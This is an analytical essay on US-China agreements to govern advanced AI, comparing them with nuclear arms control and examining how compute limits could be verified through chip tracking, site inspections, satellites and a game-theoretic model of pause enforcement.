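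A deal against misuse depends on whether the two governments fear the same people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, earlier meetings and communication channels cannot substitute for a common interest.

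The deal would also have to work differently from the nuclear one. A country needs uranium or plutonium and large factories to make a bomb, so inspectors can keep checking its material for decades. But anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them, so the controls in an AI agreement would have to apply before a model leaks or its developer publishes it.

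### Checking rules on large-scale AI

Joint work on verification may matter more for AI than it did for SALT. The United States could count Soviet silos without Soviet help, but many of the tools for checking AI would have to be inside the other country's data centres, so neither government can fully develop and test them alone.

Most proposals would check compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. One reason, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that developers of advanced AI need it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only large projects, those that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to find out whether a country is using its declared chips as it claims and whether it has undeclared ones.

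A registry that tracked each new chip from the factory to a known building would help with undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the accounts nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think such tracking is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

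Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a single large building.

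At declared sites, owners would keep accounts of what their chips did and report training runs. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips reports using all 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm only 95 per cent of that use, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. An owner could then hide a forbidden training run that needed 3.6 million chip-hours by spreading it over ten months at one site, or over one month at ten such sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens splitting a run this way to dividing a bank transfer into amounts too small to report.

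Inspectors could check a report by rerunning a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If 1 per cent of the segments were false, rerunning 100 would expose at least one false segment about 63 per cent of the time, and rerunning 300 would do so about 95 per cent of the time. Finding a computer for this is difficult, because it would handle a rival's secrets and both countries would have to trust it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this without chips that both sides trust. Fast, ordinary hardware would rerun the work, while small, simple devices would compare the results and control what information leaves.

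Some of these measures are much closer to use than others.

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Let employees reveal false reports or hidden sites | Nearly ready, but a state may intimidate staff or choose loyal ones |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false reports from outside | Already in use, though one country may not be able to show others its evidence |
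| Inspections of declared sites | Count chips and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed | Could start at once if governments grant access |
| Power meters and partial reruns | Compare the work reported with the work the chips could have done | Needs research and secure computers |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; engineers could fit some versions to existing chips |
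| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Some exist, but a determined government could probably defeat them |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for existing chips in less than two years. They expect most of the other technical measures to need years of research, but think governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run.

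Governments could therefore begin chip registries, trial inspections and research on measuring devices before agreeing on any limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) argues that this early work can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A joint trial would also make each government decide how much access it needs and how much it can allow, a question Washington never settled for the missile freeze it proposed in 1964.

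Even good monitoring of large sites could miss forbidden methods developed elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a government that develops such methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them for a training run at a large declared one. To detect this, inspectors would have to review both the methods and the training data at the declared site, which means looking more closely at what companies most want to keep secret.

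### What a country can observe without entry

No current technology makes AI as easy to monitor as satellites made missile silos. Satellites come closest with very large data centres, which have conspicuous cooling and power equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs become less visible as data centres get smaller, measuring size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size in H100 chips | Power needed | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
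|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, because one computer program recognised every such site in a sample of images and missed the smaller ones. That is a single study, and nobody was trying to hide the data centres in it. A government that disguised its data centres might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

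The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less confident. Its author, a trained image analyst, doubts that anyone can reliably find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may resemble other industrial sites. Satellite images are better for following construction at a known address. Analysts estimated from the cooling equipment at a data centre in Memphis that it could use between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with an announced 300. They could not see how many chips were inside or what those chips were doing.

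Monitoring a data centre from orbit is more like monitoring MIRVs than counting silos, because the container is visible but the important part is hidden inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means and its ban on interfering with them. That wording would protect satellites and other intelligence methods, but it would not enable them to detect a chip's activity.

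Plan A, a scenario from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies much more on access to sites. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country can be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips are at sites its auditors can check. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million chips to China, so up to about 17,000 could be elsewhere. A violator could put them in one building large enough for a satellite to notice, or spread them over several buildings too small to be noticed.

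### How long the checks stay useful

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan argues that verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's model, two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up, which leaves the leader less time to discover the violation and respond.

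The main example assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower begins six months behind. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap in ability between the two countries has not changed.

Gan then asks how likely detection must be to make cheating unattractive. Each country scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If *p* is the chance of detection in time, a country has no reason to cheat when

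2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. Reaching that figure requires more intensive monitoring as the time for a response shrinks:

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

Here *w* is the number of months in which a response would still help, and *m* is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of detections a month if someone is cheating. At the start, *m* must be about 0.032. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 for each unit of *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs *w* to be at least 6.9 months, and it stops being worthwhile in month 18.9 of the pause.

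That date depends on the terms. If both countries do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, after which the model no longer applies because the planned 36-month pause is too close to its end. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never agree. This supports developing monitoring tools early, because a country that waits until the pause to make them cheaper may lose much of the time in which they would work.

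Gan chose the scores for illustration and has no evidence for some of them, so the months are not a forecast. The calculation also treats being overtaken during the pause as a disaster, although in the main example the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. It includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the danger of revealing secrets. The dates are less reliable than the general point that the same inspections give less warning if compute keeps growing during a pause.

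### If parity and cost decide

The parity-and-cost account suggests that equality may make rivals readier to sign limits, but Gan's result suggests that it can also make those limits harder to keep. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would accept that much monitoring at the original price, but at half that price an agreement could at least begin.

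Under this account, a hotline or a joint statement would not make governments ready to agree any sooner, but officials could shorten the talks that followed by preparing texts and testing tools beforehand. The test ban is a good example. SALT is a weaker one, because the negotiations took two and a half years even though Washington had prepared a position in 1968. Prepared terms save less time when governments disagree about who should keep an advantage.

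Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan would attract Beijing by giving Chinese firms access to research and time to catch up, and would be unacceptable in Washington for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would attract Washington but be unacceptable in Beijing. Inspectors' ability to count chips under either deal would not settle which one is fair.

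It would therefore be sensible to draft more than one text, perhaps one that freezes existing compute and one that sets equal ceilings, since nobody knows how strong each country will be when talks begin. The drafts should leave the numbers blank because proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to prohibit training runs above a certain size, and the highest threshold is 1,000 times the lowest.

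### Shared dangers and reduced pressure

If the same causes produced both the small agreements and the later arms limits, negotiators should start with dangers both governments would want to prevent even if they expected to remain rivals. Lamberth and Scharre find that states most often accept limits on weapons that are not especially useful to them. A terrorist's use of AI to make a biological weapon has no military value for either country. Keeping people in control of nuclear launches would also require little sacrifice if neither government wants to give that decision to AI. A cap on the most capable models would require a much larger one.

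Governments may still see the danger differently. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues consider a multilateral agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what makes AI competition stable. This is a reason to exchange test results early, because a government that sees a rival's model help a tester plan an attack may become more worried about its own models.

An agreement on shared dangers could also make limits harder to get. An AI agreement that stopped criminals from using advanced models might reduce public concern, as the test ban did with concern about fallout, while companies went on building more powerful models. There is little evidence that the small agreements of the 1960s displaced SALT, so this is not a strong reason to refuse such an agreement. The promises a government makes at home to win support, like those made to the US Joint Chiefs over the test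 ban, are a more definite risk. If officials won support for an AI agreement by promising to speed up military AI, they would create new opponents of later limits.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and does not need the same physical infrastructure, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

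The lessons about staffs and channels apply less well to AI because its developers are privately owned. A president who agrees to limit AI training needs laws, contracts or persuasion to get companies to comply. Companies also have customers, investors and trade secrets to protect. A first agreement should therefore settle what each government can require its developers to do, which the hotline and the Outer Space Treaty never had to address.

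Copying is mainly a problem for agreements about misuse. Lamberth and Scharre think that trying to "bottle up" AI would probably fail because it is a general-purpose technology with many users. Training the most capable models still takes large numbers of chips, so this objection applies less to rules on large training runs than to rules on who may use a finished model.

Precise wording is risky when technology changes quickly. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that released poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released it from canisters instead. The later ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people, whatever their power. That wording will last longer, but a laser's purpose is harder for an inspector to measure than its power. AI negotiators face the same choice. They can set a training threshold, which inspectors can check but which soon goes out of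 date, or write a longer-lasting rule about dangerous abilities, which are hard to measure.

Fujimoto and Benz think AI arms control is least prepared in measurement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can yet give similarly conclusive evidence that an AI system will cause harm. They therefore suggest that it may be too early for limits and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures.

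Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that a precedent's failure to transfer can be useful because it shows negotiators which problem they still need to solve. For example, satellites could count missile silos, but AI has no equivalent. Hatz also argues that lessons about political interests transfer better than lessons about machinery. A government that is behind can object to a freeze whether it covers missiles or chips.

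### Two first agreements compared

Consider two agreements that Washington and Beijing might sign within the next year.

Under a misuse agreement, each government would require its developers to test whether new models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to protect the models' weights from theft. A permanently staffed office in each capital would warn its counterpart if a dangerous model leaked. The agreement would combine features of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline.

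In a verification trial, each government would open one declared data centre with about 10,000 chips to a joint team for a year. The team would count the chips every three months, measure power use, rerun a sample of harmless work that engineers had supplied for the test, and report on a fixed date. The trial would set no limits, and it would expose less than 1 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China.

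| | Misuse agreement | Verification trial |
|---|---|---|
| What each government gives up | Some freedom for its developers to release models | Some secrecy at one site |
| Benefit if no limits ever follow | Fewer leaks and faster warnings | Better instruments, which each country could also use to regulate its own companies |
| Prediction of the step-by-step account | Offices and habits from the agreement help later talks | Experience with inspection removes an obstacle to limits |
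| Prediction of the parity-and-cost account | No effect on the date of limits | No effect on when talks begin, but quicker talks once they do |
| Prediction of the shared-causes account | Success if both governments fear the same misuse | Little progress unless both already want something verified |
| Most likely way to fail | A dispute over whether a leak was deliberate | Refusal by the military or the companies to let inspectors in |

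The misuse agreement would be easier to sign and would prevent harm sooner. Its benefits do not depend on any theory about SALT, so a government that could get only one agreement should probably choose it. The trial would do more to prepare for limits under both the step-by-step and parity-and-cost accounts, because it would address a problem satellites cannot solve. The two could share a staff, so the technical team would still have work if political interest in the trial faded.

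For the misuse agreement, these would be signs within a year or two that it was leading further:

- The two offices keep working through a serious dispute over Taiwan or chip exports.
- A developer delays a release because of a test result from the other country.
- The governments extend the rules from misuse by outsiders to their own most capable models.

For the trial, the signs would be different:

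- In the second year, each government lets the other choose a site from a longer list.
- Officials use the measurements to fill in numbers in a draft limit.
- A military or intelligence agency drops an objection to inspections and gives the trial as its reason.

Regular meetings would not be enough to support the step-by-step account, since India and Pakistan have kept up yearly exchanges without limiting their arsenals. Greater Chinese interest in limits would be ambiguous if Chinese models were catching up at the same time, because the parity-and-cost account also predicts it in that case. A sudden change after a serious AI accident would fit the shared-causes account. If an agency changed its mind because of the trial, with no accident and no shift in the balance between the two countries, that would be much better evidence for the step-by-step account.
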